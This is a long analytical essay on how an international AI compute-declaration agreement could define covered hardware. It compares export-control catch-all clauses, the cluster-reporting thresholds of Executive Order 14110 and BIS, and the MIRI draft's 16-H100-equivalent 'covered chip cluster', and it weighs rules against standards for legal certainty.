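A German case from 2003 shows what officials and courts have to establish about an ordinary-looking export. According to DW's *Trial of Nuke Tube Businessman Begins* (2003), prosecutors charged the head of a German company, Optronic, with trying to ship 214 aluminium tubes to North Korea for its nuclear weapons programme. The German secret service had alerted the French authorities, and in April 2003 the shipment, carried by a French freighter, got no further than the Egyptian port of Damietta. Prosecutors also charged two employees of a Hamburg shipping firm, who had allegedly disguised the shipment by declaring that the tubes were for the Chinese aircraft industry. According to OODA Loop's *German trio face arms charges*, the tubes were made in Britain, and German authorities believed that a North Korean state company had ordered them.

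It is uncertain whether a catch-all clause was the legal basis for the German action. DW describes the charges as breaches of arms export regulations and embargoes, and OODA Loop refers to a failure to obtain permission, but neither names the provision. The tubes may have been on a control list, since the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list includes aluminium tubes that are more than 75 millimetres in diameter and made of an alloy capable of a tensile strength of at least 460 megapascals. If Optronic's tubes met both conditions, the exporter needed a licence whatever the customer wanted them for. If not, the obvious alternative legal basis was the catch-all clause in the EU regulation then in force. The regulation already had this clause a year before the Group adopted paragraph 5.

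Assuming the tubes were unlisted, a catch-all clause could have required the exporter to get a licence for them from Germany's export licensing office. The difficult part would be showing that this requirement had been triggered. A letter from the office about the North Korean order would have triggered it as soon as the exporter received the letter. Without a letter, prosecutors would have needed to prove that the exporter was aware of the nuclear purpose.

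The defence argued that the Hamburg firm had initially received approval for the shipment and only later run into trouble with the authorities, whom it accused of entrapment. The court immediately dismissed the entrapment claim. The defence's timeline is still relevant under an informed-by-the-authority trigger, where it matters when officials told the exporter that it needed a licence. The false destination would matter more under an awareness trigger, because proof that the exporter knew about it would be strong evidence that the exporter did not believe the sale was innocent.

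The case also shows why the wording of the purpose matters. The experts DW cites estimated that centrifuges made from the tubes might have yielded some 10 kilograms of enriched uranium over two years. Power reactors also use enriched uranium, and the Group's guidelines treat isotope separation as a fuel-cycle activity, so under paragraph 5 alone a government would have to connect the tubes with explosives as well as with centrifuges. That was not difficult in North Korea's case, because the country had recently said it had enough plutonium for six atomic bombs. It could be much harder in the case of a country with a civilian enrichment programme and no declared interest in weapons.

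### How often governments use catch-alls

Official statistics show little about how often catch-alls stop an export. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026), for example, does not separate denials under a catch-all from denials of listed goods. It reports that EU member states issued 487 denials and 18,549 individual licences in 2024, or about 38 licences for each denial. The denied exports were worth €0.2 billion, or 0.01% of the EU's exports of goods to the rest of the world.

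Its figures on approved exports come slightly closer. Individual licences in the category "other/non-listed items" were worth €3.2 billion in 2024, or 9% of the total by value. The category's name suggests that it also contains listed goods that fit nowhere else, and the non-listed part covers more than Article 4. The EU's guidelines for collecting the data, reproduced in Respectus' *EU - Dual-use Regulation 2021/821*, count controls under Articles 4, 5, 9 and 10 as catch-all controls. Article 5 concerns unlisted surveillance technology. Articles 9 and 10 let governments control goods that are on a national list but not on the common EU one, so some of the controls counted as catch-all rely on closed lists.

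Earlier figures are no more helpful. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2022) gives 559 denials for 2020 but warns that not all member states collect all the data. It also says that reliable information on total dual-use exports, including unlisted goods, is hard to obtain. Trade statistics have no category for such goods, and an unlisted pump becomes subject to control only because of its intended use.

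British figures suggest that a catch-all can affect a significant number of exports. The United Kingdom refused 600 standard individual export licences in 2024, compared with an annual average of 304 between 2008 and 2023, according to Cooley's *UK Government Unveils 2024 Export Control Trends* (2025). Most of the refusals were for exports to China, and Cooley links them particularly to new military end-use controls, which apply to unlisted goods and which the government had extended to China. The figures do not show how many of the 600 refusals depended on these controls, so a stricter policy on listed goods could explain part of the increase. Refusals were still only 5% of decisions on this type of licence.

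Counts of denials also miss some of the effect of catch-alls, because a company that receives a warning letter may abandon the sale without applying for a licence, and one that notices something suspicious may turn the customer away. The low numbers are weak evidence that catch-alls achieve little. They suggest only that officials formally refuse a small share of exports, which is easier to manage than a duty to assess every item a country already owns.

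### From supercomputers to AI training

American end-use controls began to cover large computing systems directly in October 2022, when BIS (2022) introduced a rule on items intended for supercomputers in China. BIS argued that China was using these machines to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones, and to improve military decision-making. It had already put several Chinese organisations connected with supercomputing on its Entity List, which names parties that face additional licence requirements, but the new rule applied to supercomputers regardless of who owned them.

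The regulations define a supercomputer by its capacity and its volume. It is a system with a combined theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit calculations, or at least 200 petaflops in 32-bit ones, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The space is enough for 400 large equipment racks, each 4 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 6.5 feet high:

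$$400 \times 4 \times 4 \times 6.5 = 41{,}600$$

NVIDIA rates the main version of the H100 at 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second. One hundred petaflops is 100,000 trillion operations per second, so about 1,500 H100s would reach the threshold:

$$100{,}000 \div 67 \approx 1{,}493$$

At eight chips per server and four servers per rack, the chips would fill 47 racks, a small part of the permitted space. The definition, like Adjusted Peak Performance, counts the calculations on long numbers that matter in scientific work, so a processor that handled only numbers of 16 bits or fewer would add nothing to the total, however useful it was for AI.

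Section 744.23 is still an end-use clause, because the exporter's duty depends on what the item is for, and the capacity threshold only defines the forbidden destination. If a company sells ten encryption chips covered by the section and knows that they will go into a Chinese supercomputer, it needs a licence, even though the chips add almost nothing to the machine's power. It also needs a licence for covered parts that it knows will be used to repair the machine. The company therefore has to find out about its customer's whole system as well as its own product.

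The supercomputer rule applies only to chips, computers and components under certain entries of the US control list, so it is not a complete catch-all. Some of these entries cover lower-performance products that otherwise need a licence for only a few destinations. In 2022 the rule applied only if the supercomputer was in China or on its way there. By February 2025 BIS had extended it to Macau and every destination in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under arms embargoes.

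BIS recognised in 2022 that an end-use control is weak when exporters cannot discover the end use. Existing controls on Americans' support for weapons programmes generally applied only when the person knew of the forbidden purpose, and China's policy of combining civilian and military research made that purpose harder to identify. For some activities related to advanced chip production, BIS therefore required a licence even when the American could not determine the product's precise use. This requirement was based on how advanced the chips were, which can be measured, rather than on what they were for.

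Under section 744.23, an exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the regulations if it knows the item will help to make chips at a Chinese factory that produces advanced ones. If it does not know whether the factory produces advanced chips, it still needs a licence, but only for certain equipment, materials, software and technology in the electronics category. An exporter therefore gains little by not finding out what the factory produces, at least for the goods most useful in making chips.

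For certain advanced chips, the section's licence requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered instead of on the purpose. A delivery to a data centre in a third country can require a licence if the operator or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. An exporter can usually find out where a company is headquartered more easily than it can determine the purpose of a model that the company has not yet trained.

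AI training became an explicit concern of the catch-all controls on 13 May 2025. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes three activities that may require a licence:

- A company exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips to a party, such as a foreign cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country, or in Macau.
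- A cloud provider or similar company already has the chips, and somebody transfers them to a new user or a new use, knowing that they will serve to train models for such companies.
- An American provides support or performs a contract, service or job, knowing that the work will or may help to train models for such companies.

The statement applies the catch-all controls only when there is knowledge both of who the training is for and that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Suppose a cloud provider in Malaysia rents American chips to a Chinese company that is training a translation model. If the provider knows of no connection with such weapons or military intelligence, the training does not meet the statement's condition, although another rule may still require a licence. If the provider learns that an intelligence agency commissioned the model,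 the same training run may need a licence under the catch-all controls.

The transfer of chips that a provider already holds is the closest parallel to a declaration of existing hardware. US export law can treat a change of use as a new transfer even when the chips stay in the same rack. A company that proceeds without a required licence risks civil or criminal penalties. BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List, without proving a violation, if it trains models for Chinese or other D:5 companies and those models could support these uses.

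### From licensing to declaring

An export licence requirement lets a government judge a transaction before it happens. When a company proposes to send goods to a customer, officials can consult intelligence the company has never seen. They can refuse on suspicion, without proving that the customer is building a weapon. If they refuse wrongly, the company loses a sale and the customer may have to find another supplier.

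In a treaty that requires declarations, the state itself reports its hardware, usually when it is already running. The verifier has no transaction to approve or refuse. A state that declares it is using 10,000 accelerators to train a large model has met its duty to declare, and the training can continue unless another part of the agreement forbids it. If the state declares nothing, the verifier can accuse it of a breach only after finding the accelerators and showing that the clause covered them.

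Export control and declarations also differ in who lacks knowledge of the end use. An exporter may not know what a customer intends, and the knowledge test protects it from punishment for facts it could not have discovered. A declaring state knows what its own laboratories are doing and can compel private companies to explain their work, so it needs such protection much less. The verifier lacks this knowledge. Under an end-use clause, it would have to check another party's intentions, which that party may be able to hide with little more than a false description of the work.

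The informed-by-the-authority trigger would also work differently in a treaty. When a licensing office tells a company that a pump may be intended for a weapon, the company needs a licence to export it, even if the suspicion later turns out to be wrong. A treaty could similarly let a verifier name a data centre and require the state to declare the hardware in it. The state would then have to declare the hardware because the verifier had asked, whatever the hardware was for. This power might be useful, but the verifier would first need to know about the data centre.

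A licence application also concerns a planned export at a particular time, whereas a state may hold accelerators for years and use them for many purposes. When the cloud company in the earlier example moves 2,000 chips from video recommendations to model training, an agreement with an end-use clause has to specify how soon the state must report the change and what happens if the training lasts only a week. American rules treat a new use as a transfer, which helps to identify the change, but they depend on somebody inside the company or the cloud provider admitting that the use has changed.

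Governments can enforce that kind of duty against companies. EU member states had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff working on dual-use controls in 2024. They carried out 1,353 compliance audits and imposed 144 penalties, according to the European Commission. But when a state applies an end-use clause to its own secret training project, it has no independent licensing office above it, and the officials who decide whether the project must be declared may work for the government that wants to hide it.

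Export catch-alls are more useful as a model for the domestic laws behind a declaration. A state could require companies to notify a ministry when they know they are using unlisted hardware to train large models, just as Article 4 requires exporters to report a known weapons use. The ministry would then decide whether to include the hardware in the national declaration. The agreement could also require a state to declare any large private cluster whose use it cannot establish, similar to the American treatment of chip factories whose technology is unknown. This would give a government a reason to question its companies, but it would not help with a cluster the government runs itself, because the government could claim to know that the cluster's purpose was innocent.

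## Clauses based on total computing capacity

An aggregate-capacity clause would remove that excuse, because a state would have to declare a large cluster whatever its purpose. To apply such a clause, an official decides which hardware counts, converts each item to a common unit and decides which machines form one set. The official then adds up the set's capacity and compares the total with a threshold.

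Suppose a research institute has 12 H100s and 10 smaller accelerators with a TPP of 8,000 each, and the threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, or 253,440 TPP. If all 22 accelerators are in one machine room, their total is

$$12 \times 15{,}840 + 10 \times 8{,}000 = 270{,}080,$$

and the state must declare them. If the smaller accelerators are in another city with no fast connection to the H100s, the institute may have two sets, of 190,080 and 80,000 TPP, and the state owes nothing for either. It also owes nothing if the agreement does not treat the smaller accelerators as AI hardware. The arithmetic is easy, so most disputes would be about what to include in it.

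### The reporting rule in Executive Order 14110

The United States had a rule of this kind from October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, until his successor revoked the order in January 2025. The rule applied to companies and other holders of hardware, not to states. The order required the Commerce Department to make anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" report its existence, location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023).

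The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define such clusters and gave an interim definition. It covered a set of machines in a single data centre, with network connections of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for training AI. The machines had to be "transitively connected", meaning that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the set even if A and C have no direct link. Without this requirement, an owner could have argued that a large cluster was many small ones.

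The definition did not mention AI chips. It counted machines of any type, provided that they had capacity for training AI. For the H100, with 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the threshold works out at

$$\frac{10^{20}}{990 \times 10^{12}} \approx 101{,}000 \text{ chips}.$$

This is roughly 6,300 times the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents in the research institute example.

The figure of 101,000 assumes 16-bit operations, but the order referred only to "integer or floating-point operations". Data Center Dynamics noted that it was unclear which precision companies should use. The choice makes a large difference:

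| Number format | H100 peak, trillion operations per second | H100s needed to reach 10<sup>20</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 | 1,490,000 |
| 16-bit | 990 | 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 1,980 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,960 | 25,300 |

With sparsity, the chip skips some multiplications by zero. NVIDIA advertises twice the normal speed for models whose zeros follow a suitable pattern, but many training runs cannot use sparsity.

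The owner of 60,000 H100s was therefore below the threshold at 16 bits and above it at 8 bits. The words "theoretical maximum" suggest the fastest format that developers use for training, which would favour the 8-bit figure, but an owner could have reasonably argued for 16 bits. A threshold in TPP would have avoided this argument, since an H100 has the same TPP at both bit lengths.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

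BIS sent a mandatory survey to developers of large models in January 2024. That September it proposed a standing rule in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal kept the threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second but excluded sparsity and specified that one multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. This removed two possible errors, each of which could change a total by a factor of two. The proposal still did not name a number format, so the 8-bit and 16-bit readings both remained possible.

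BIS's proposal also changed the definition of a set. It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. Suppose a company has two sites, each with 60,000 H100s, connected at 400 gigabits per second. At 16-bit precision, neither site reached the threshold in the executive order, but under the proposal the company could have to report them as one cluster of 120,000. However, a cluster of machines connected at 200 gigabits per second would have met the order's network test but not the proposal's.

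Even the two-site case is uncertain. The draft regulation refers to "data center networking", while the accompanying explanation refers only to "networking". A company could argue that a cable between two cities is not data-centre networking. The draft also does not specify whether the speed is that of one cable or the combined speed of all connections between two machines.

Companies above the threshold would have notified BIS every quarter, including about clusters they planned to acquire or develop within six months. BIS would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. After reporting, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop. The threshold was so high that BIS would have had few reports to process. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, and that the survey would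 take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year.

The proposal was less suitable as a model for an inventory. The order applied to anyone who possessed a cluster, but the draft regulation described the reportable activity as "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of one. BIS evidently meant to include existing clusters, because its explanation mentions companies that have already developed them. But a company that had owned the same cluster for years could argue that it was doing none of those things. A declaration agreement would need to use the word "possess" or set a date on which states must count what they hold.

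BIS does not appear to have finalised the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, described it as unadopted in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), whose summary was based on a copy from November 2024. The executive order behind the rule lapsed two months later.

### Export rules and power limits

BIS has also used total capacity in export rules, and these have not lasted either. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes the rule as concerned mainly with total computing power rather than the number of chips. In May, three days before companies had to comply, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Tom's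 Hardware, a later draft linked the type of licence to planned computing capacity, with one tier for shipments of up to 1,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department withdrew that draft in March 2026.

In May 2025 BIS also issued guidance for exporters that uses electrical power as a measure of capacity, which the law firm Wiley summarises in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* (2025). Under the guidance, exporters should find out whether a customer's data centre can run more than 10 megawatts of servers containing advanced chips, and should look more closely at any data centre at or above that mark. BIS worried that a site of this size might give countries of concern access to enough chips to train AI models. A data centre that reaches 10 megawatts is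 subject to extra checks but does not have to be reported.

The European Union already requires data centres to report based on their power demand. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, owners and operators of data centres whose installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts must report every year on matters such as energy use. Because the directive aims to save energy, it covers a bank's data centre as well as an AI company's, and the reports do not give total computing power. The directive exempts data centres that exclusively serve defence or civil protection. An AI agreement with the same exemption would leave out some of the hardware that other states most wanted to know about.

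Electrical power is a practical unit because an operator knows how much its site can supply without looking up chip specifications, and an outsider can estimate it from transformers and cooling equipment. Converting power to computing capacity is less reliable. A server with eight H100s draws at most about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts is enough for 1,000 such servers, or 8,000 H100s, ignoring cooling. A newer chip that does twice as much computing per watt would double the building's capacity with the same power supply. The computing capacity that fits under a limit in megawatts therefore changes as chips change, and so far it has grown.

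The thresholds differ enormously in size when converted to H100s:

| Rule | Threshold | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Draft international agreement | More than 253,440 TPP | More than 16 |
| EU energy reporting | 500 kilowatts | 400 |
| BIS guidance, May 2025 | 10 megawatts | 8,000 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second | 101,000, at 16 bits |

### The covered chip cluster

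The lowest threshold in the table is from a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of AI systems far more capable than humans. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for this.

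The draft would prohibit training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. To enforce these limits, each state would have to place every covered chip cluster in a facility it had declared to the coalition's technical body. The state would have 120 days to do this and to submit a register of the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips in each cluster, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The capacity test therefore only determines which clusters go on the register, where the state would have to itemise their contents. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body has had their destruction certified.

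A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with a total capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents. The draft's examples include three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building, a pod of 32 Google TPU v6e chips and every supercomputer. Two eight-chip H100 servers contain exactly 16 H100s, so their computing capacity alone does not meet the definition.

The agreement exists in two versions with slightly different numbers. The one on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies rates an H100 at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 15,840 TPP per chip and 253,440 for 16 chips. The 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues uses 989 trillion, which gives 15,824 and 253,184. Scher and colleagues cite a page they consulted on 15 November 2025, so they finished the paper on or after that date. The web page is undated, but the paper is probably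 the later version because it is more detailed.

The totals differ by only 0.1%, but that could matter for hardware at the threshold. NVIDIA's published figures imply about 989.5 trillion operations per second per chip, or 253,312 TPP for two eight-chip servers, which is above the paper's total and below the website's. An official who relied on the definition of the unit would conclude that 16 H100s equal 16 H100-equivalents and are therefore not covered, while one who relied on the paper's TPP figure could conclude that they are covered. A final text would need to give one authoritative number.

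Both versions refer to "aggregate effective computing capacity", which could suggest the capacity that chips achieve in practice. If 24 H100s run at half their peak speed, a state might claim that their effective capacity is that of only 12. The definition rules this out by basing the total on the sum of each chip's TPP, a theoretical peak. The drafters could delete "effective", since it only creates room for argument.

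### When chips form one set

The draft provides three alternative tests for a networked cluster, and chips need to meet only one:

- The chips are physically in the same place.
- The connections between their machines have a combined speed of more than 25 gigabits per second.
- Somebody has networked the chips to perform workloads together.

The location test is the easiest to check, but the draft does not define how close the chips must be. Its example of three servers in one building suggests that being in the same building is enough. The test does not require a network or a common owner. If five companies each keep eight H100s in the same building that rents space for servers, the 40 chips would apparently form one cluster even if no cable connected the companies' machines.

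Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so two enthusiasts with ordinary home connections would not create a cluster by accident. Unlike the American rules, the draft specifies that the figure is the sum of the bandwidth between separate machines, so an owner could not stay below it by using several slower cables.

The workload test has no minimum speed, so it would cover chips in different cities that exchange data slowly but work together to train one model. It also has the same weakness as an end-use clause, because the chips might form a set only while they worked on a joint project.

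The opening words of the definition are also too broad. A covered chip cluster is "any set of AI chips or networked cluster", and in ordinary language any group of objects is a set, so 17 H100s in 17 different universities would qualify. This is almost certainly unintended, because Article V lets unmonitored chips stay outside declared facilities if nobody brings them together or networks them to exceed the threshold. But the definition itself should include that condition.

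### The memory criterion

Unlike the web version, the paper also covers any set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Scher and colleagues say this memory test is meant to prevent illicit training across several small sets of chips. With more memory, each set could hold a larger part of the model and so rely less on slow connections to the others.

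NVIDIA's H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory, shows the effect. A laboratory could keep 16 H200s under the web version, because they amount to 16 H100-equivalents. Under the paper, it could keep only nine, since ten have

$$10 \times 141 = 1{,}410 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

The criterion accounts for something TPP leaves out, but it also gives officials another quantity to calculate. They need to know what "accelerator memory" includes. In some computers, the main processor and the graphics processor share one pool of memory, and the draft does not explain whether all of it counts.

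### Why 16

The threshold follows largely from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that developers use 8-bit numbers and achieve half the chips' peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s would then reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the level at which monitoring begins, in

$$\frac{10^{22}}{16 \times 1{,}980 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5} \approx 631{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

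or 7.3 days. The prohibited level of 10<sup>24</sup> is 100 times higher and would take two years. Somebody with undeclared chips could therefore break the reporting rule in a week, but would need unusual patience to break the prohibition.

A similar calculation helps to explain why Executive Order 14110 had such a different threshold. At half its peak speed, a cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second would complete a prohibited run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in less than six hours. But the order required developers to report much larger models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a run of that size would take the same cluster about 23 days. The right threshold for an AI agreement depends on how much training is thought to be dangerous.

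Cost was another reason. Sixteen H100s sold for about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals owned that many, so the rule would rarely affect hobbyists. Scher and colleagues also think training on this scale is probably safe to leave unsupervised, as long as states ban research into better training methods. The threshold depends heavily on that ban. If researchers found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing, 16 H100s could do what 160 do now. According to the website, 16 is twice the limit that the book called clearly safe, and the draft's commentary says the threshold might have to fall to eight.

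The strongest practical objection is that verifiers may not be able to find clusters this small. The commentary on the draft, which is also on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, says that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably relatively easy. The difficulty is uncertain at 1,000 chips and is expected to be quite high below 100. A threshold of 16 is well below that. The commentary suggests that states could begin with the largest sites, declaring those above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those above 10,000 in the following 30. This would suit the verifier's abilities better, but it would give a dishonest state time to hide its smaller clusters.

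A numerical threshold is simple to amend. In the paper, the head of the technical body may immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, approves it. This is much faster than the unused procedure for amending the Additional Protocol's annexes, but a state could have to declare a laboratory that it had no duty to declare the day before.

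### What counts as an AI chip

The draft's threshold is exact, but the definition of the hardware that counts towards it is open-ended. The draft defines "AI chips" as specialised chips designed primarily for AI computations, "including but not limited to" those used to train and run models. The definition includes GPUs and may include hardware built for other purposes if it can be effectively repurposed. A bracketed note leaves a more precise definition to an annex that the draft does not contain.

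These parts conflict for some chips. A graphics card for video games is a GPU, but its manufacturer did not design it primarily for AI. Suppose an animation studio has 100 graphics cards with a TPP of 3,000 each. They total 300,000 TPP, so the studio has a covered chip cluster if the cards count as AI chips and nothing to report if they do not. According to the commentary, owners of old games consoles will not cross the threshold by accident, but a studio like this one might.

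Ordinary processors create the same uncertainty, because some recent ones contain circuits for the matrix calculations that AI models use. Suppose a hospital has a machine room with 10 H100s and 100 server processors, each with a TPP of 1,600. The H100s come to 158,400 TPP, well below the threshold. With the processors, the total is

$$158{,}400 + 100 \times 1{,}600 = 318{,}400,$$

and the state must declare the whole set. The figures for the processors and the graphics cards are invented, but the same machines can fall on either side of the line without anyone buying, moving or reconfiguring them.

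Scher and colleagues recognise that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and say they avoid relying on one by measuring total capacity. They say states must submit hardware to monitoring if it exceeds the threshold and could be configured to train or run AI models. This rule would be coherent but very broad, since almost any modern computer can run small models. The rule in their commentary also differs from the formal definition, which begins with what a chip was designed for, so an official would not know which to follow.

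The annex would therefore decide much of what the clause covers. Drafters could use it to list products, which would bring back the problem of unlisted chips. They could instead count only chips that meet a minimum, such as 1,600 TPP, which would include the hospital's processors but exclude slightly slower ones. They could also include every chip above a certain performance density. Any of these choices would put a list or a set of parameters inside the aggregate-capacity clause that someone would have to keep up to date.

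### Who declares shared hardware

Several organisations often own or rent parts of the same cluster. An investment fund may own the chips, a property company the building and a cloud provider the servers, while an AI developer rents all the computing power for a year. The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 applied to those who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster. The fund and the cloud provider could both fit that description, but perhaps not the developer, which would know the most about how the chips were being used. A ministry that adds up the reports will count 20,000 chips as 40,000 if two companies report them, or miss them entirely if each company assumes that the other has reported.

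The EU's directive reduces the risk of a gap by placing the duty on both owners and operators, though the same hardware may then be declared twice. A ministry could use serial numbers to remove duplicates, which is a good reason to collect the numbers, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft proposes. The five companies with eight H100s each raise a different problem, because none has enough chips to exceed the threshold and each may be unaware of what its neighbours have. The building's owner is best placed to add up the total, but it would need a right to ask its tenants what is in their servers.

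Article V of the draft assigns each state the clusters within its jurisdiction. This works for a data centre in one country, even if a foreign company owns it. But the draft's network tests can count chips in different countries as one cluster. If a company has 10 H100s in France and 10 in Germany, with a fast link between them, the 20 form a covered chip cluster, although neither group has more than 16. Article V does not specify whether France, Germany or both should register it.

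## Legal certainty for the declaring state

Legal certainty is a declaring state's ability to know before the deadline what it must declare and when an omission would be a breach. The French and German governments, for example, would both want to know by then which of them had to register those 20 chips. A state may also know exactly which chips an agreement covers but not whether missing 30 of them in an honest count of 10,000 would be a breach.

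States need legal certainty partly because private companies own much of the hardware. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) contrasts the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere with agreements to cut sulphur dioxide emissions. Only states test nuclear weapons, so a government can comply with the test ban by controlling its own conduct. To cut emissions, it has to change what power companies and drivers do, which normally takes a law, detailed regulations and officials to enforce them.

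A ministry implementing a compute agreement can copy a list of chips into domestic law almost word for word. If the treaty instead refers to "hardware that may be used to train large AI models", the ministry first has to decide what that means, and ministries in 40 countries may interpret it differently.

Governments would probably want to fine or prosecute companies that failed to report. Courts in many countries will not convict anyone under a provision too vague for them to have known what it required. An animation studio that left out 100 graphics cards because its lawyer thought they were not AI chips would have a reasonable defence. The government might then be unable to make companies report hardware that it still had to declare to other states.

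Other parties may also treat a disputed omission as cheating. During the Cold War, the United States accused the Soviet Union every year of breaking arms control treaties. Except for a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, Chayes and Chayes consider all of these alleged violations contestable, meaning that a detached observer could not readily have said whether the Soviet Union had broken a treaty.

### What a list leaves open

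With a closed list of product names, the declaring state and the verifier reach the same answer about which hardware must be declared. Measurable parameters stay current longer than product names, but they often come with exceptions that need interpreting.

The US entry 3A090, for example, excludes less powerful chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres. Suppose a manufacturer designs a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a performance density of 6.67 for desktop workstations, and its brochures mention no other use. A distributor then mounts 600 of them in server racks and advertises the racks to cloud companies. The chip's figures place it within the entry, but the exclusion may still apply, depending on whether a distributor's advertisement counts as marketing. An exporter has to answer that question once, for a product it is about to sell, whereas a declaring state might have to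 answer it for chips that its companies bought years earlier, and a new advertisement could change the answer.

Drafters could remove the doubt by deleting the exclusion, but the entry would then cover many more workstations, which the state would have to declare.

Drafters could also try to settle every doubtful case in the text. American negotiators moved in this direction with the Soviet Union because they thought detailed agreements left less room for interpretation. The 1963 test ban is two or three pages long, while Chayes and Chayes compare the later Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) to a telephone book. They warn that detail has its own difficulties. Lawyers often assume that a text which mentions one thing deliberately leaves out another, so if an entry names graphics processors, a state could argue that other accelerators are exempt. A very long text may also make sense only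 to a few experts. A ministry with three officials might be unable to apply a list of 200 technical entries, even if an American export lawyer might find it clear.

### Rules, standards and how often they apply

An open clause is quicker to write than a closed list, and its drafters do not have to foresee every kind of hardware. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) analyses this choice economically. Kaplow calls a law a rule if somebody works out its content before people act, and a standard if an authority works it out afterwards. A speed limit of 90 kilometres per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Rules usually take more work to write. Standards take more work to apply, because each person has to predict what the authority will decide, and the authority then has to decide it. A rule is therefore worth the extra work of writing it when people have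 to apply it often.

Kaplow separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is, so the distinction between closed lists and catch-all clauses does not match the one between rules and standards. An aggregate-capacity clause with a threshold of 253,440 TPP is very broad, but most of it is a rule, since an official can calculate the total before the deadline. The undefined parts of the term "covered chip cluster", such as how close together chips must be, are standards. The phrase "especially designed or prepared" is also a standard, even though it appears in a closed list. An end-use clause that covers hardware companies may use for training is almost entirely a standard.

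A simple calculation shows why frequency matters. Suppose experts need 6,000 more working days to agree on a precise entry than on an open clause. Suppose also that an official takes one day to decide whether the entry covers a machine room, and 11 days to decide whether the clause does. The entry repays its extra cost after

$$\frac{6{,}000}{11 - 1} = 600 \text{ decisions}.$$

BIS expected its 2024 reporting proposal, which had very high thresholds, to affect no more than 15 companies. If each company needed four decisions a year, that would make 60 a year, and the entry would take ten years to break even. New chips would probably have made it obsolete by then. If a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents led to 5,000 decisions a year, the entry would break even in about six weeks. All these figures except the 15 companies are invented, but they show that precise drafting is much more valuable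 when the threshold is low.

A rule clearly suits commercial accelerators, because manufacturers make many identical copies and one decision about the H100 applies to every H100 in the world. Custom chips and experimental hardware are fewer and vary more, so a standard may take less work for them.

Chip designs change quickly, so the parties to an international agreement would have to keep rewriting a rule, which makes standards more attractive. But someone has to decide what a standard requires in practice. Courts do this in domestic law, and their decisions guide later cases. Chayes and Chayes point out that states generally have no compulsory way to settle disputes over interpretation, and that a state acting in good faith may maintain its own reading. A vague term in a treaty could therefore stay vague for decades.

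Between rivals, this lack of a court is probably the more serious problem. Chayes and Chayes accept that a broad standard can work better than detailed regulations if there is some confidence in those who apply it. Their example is the North Atlantic Treaty, which has lasted despite its very general language. But its members are allies, while the United States and China would begin a compute agreement without that confidence.

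### Honest misreading and deliberate cheating

Chayes and Chayes argue that states seldom break treaties deliberately. More often, they think, states fall short because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the ability to comply, or the necessary changes take time. Where the text is ambiguous, two governments can honestly disagree about what a treaty requires.

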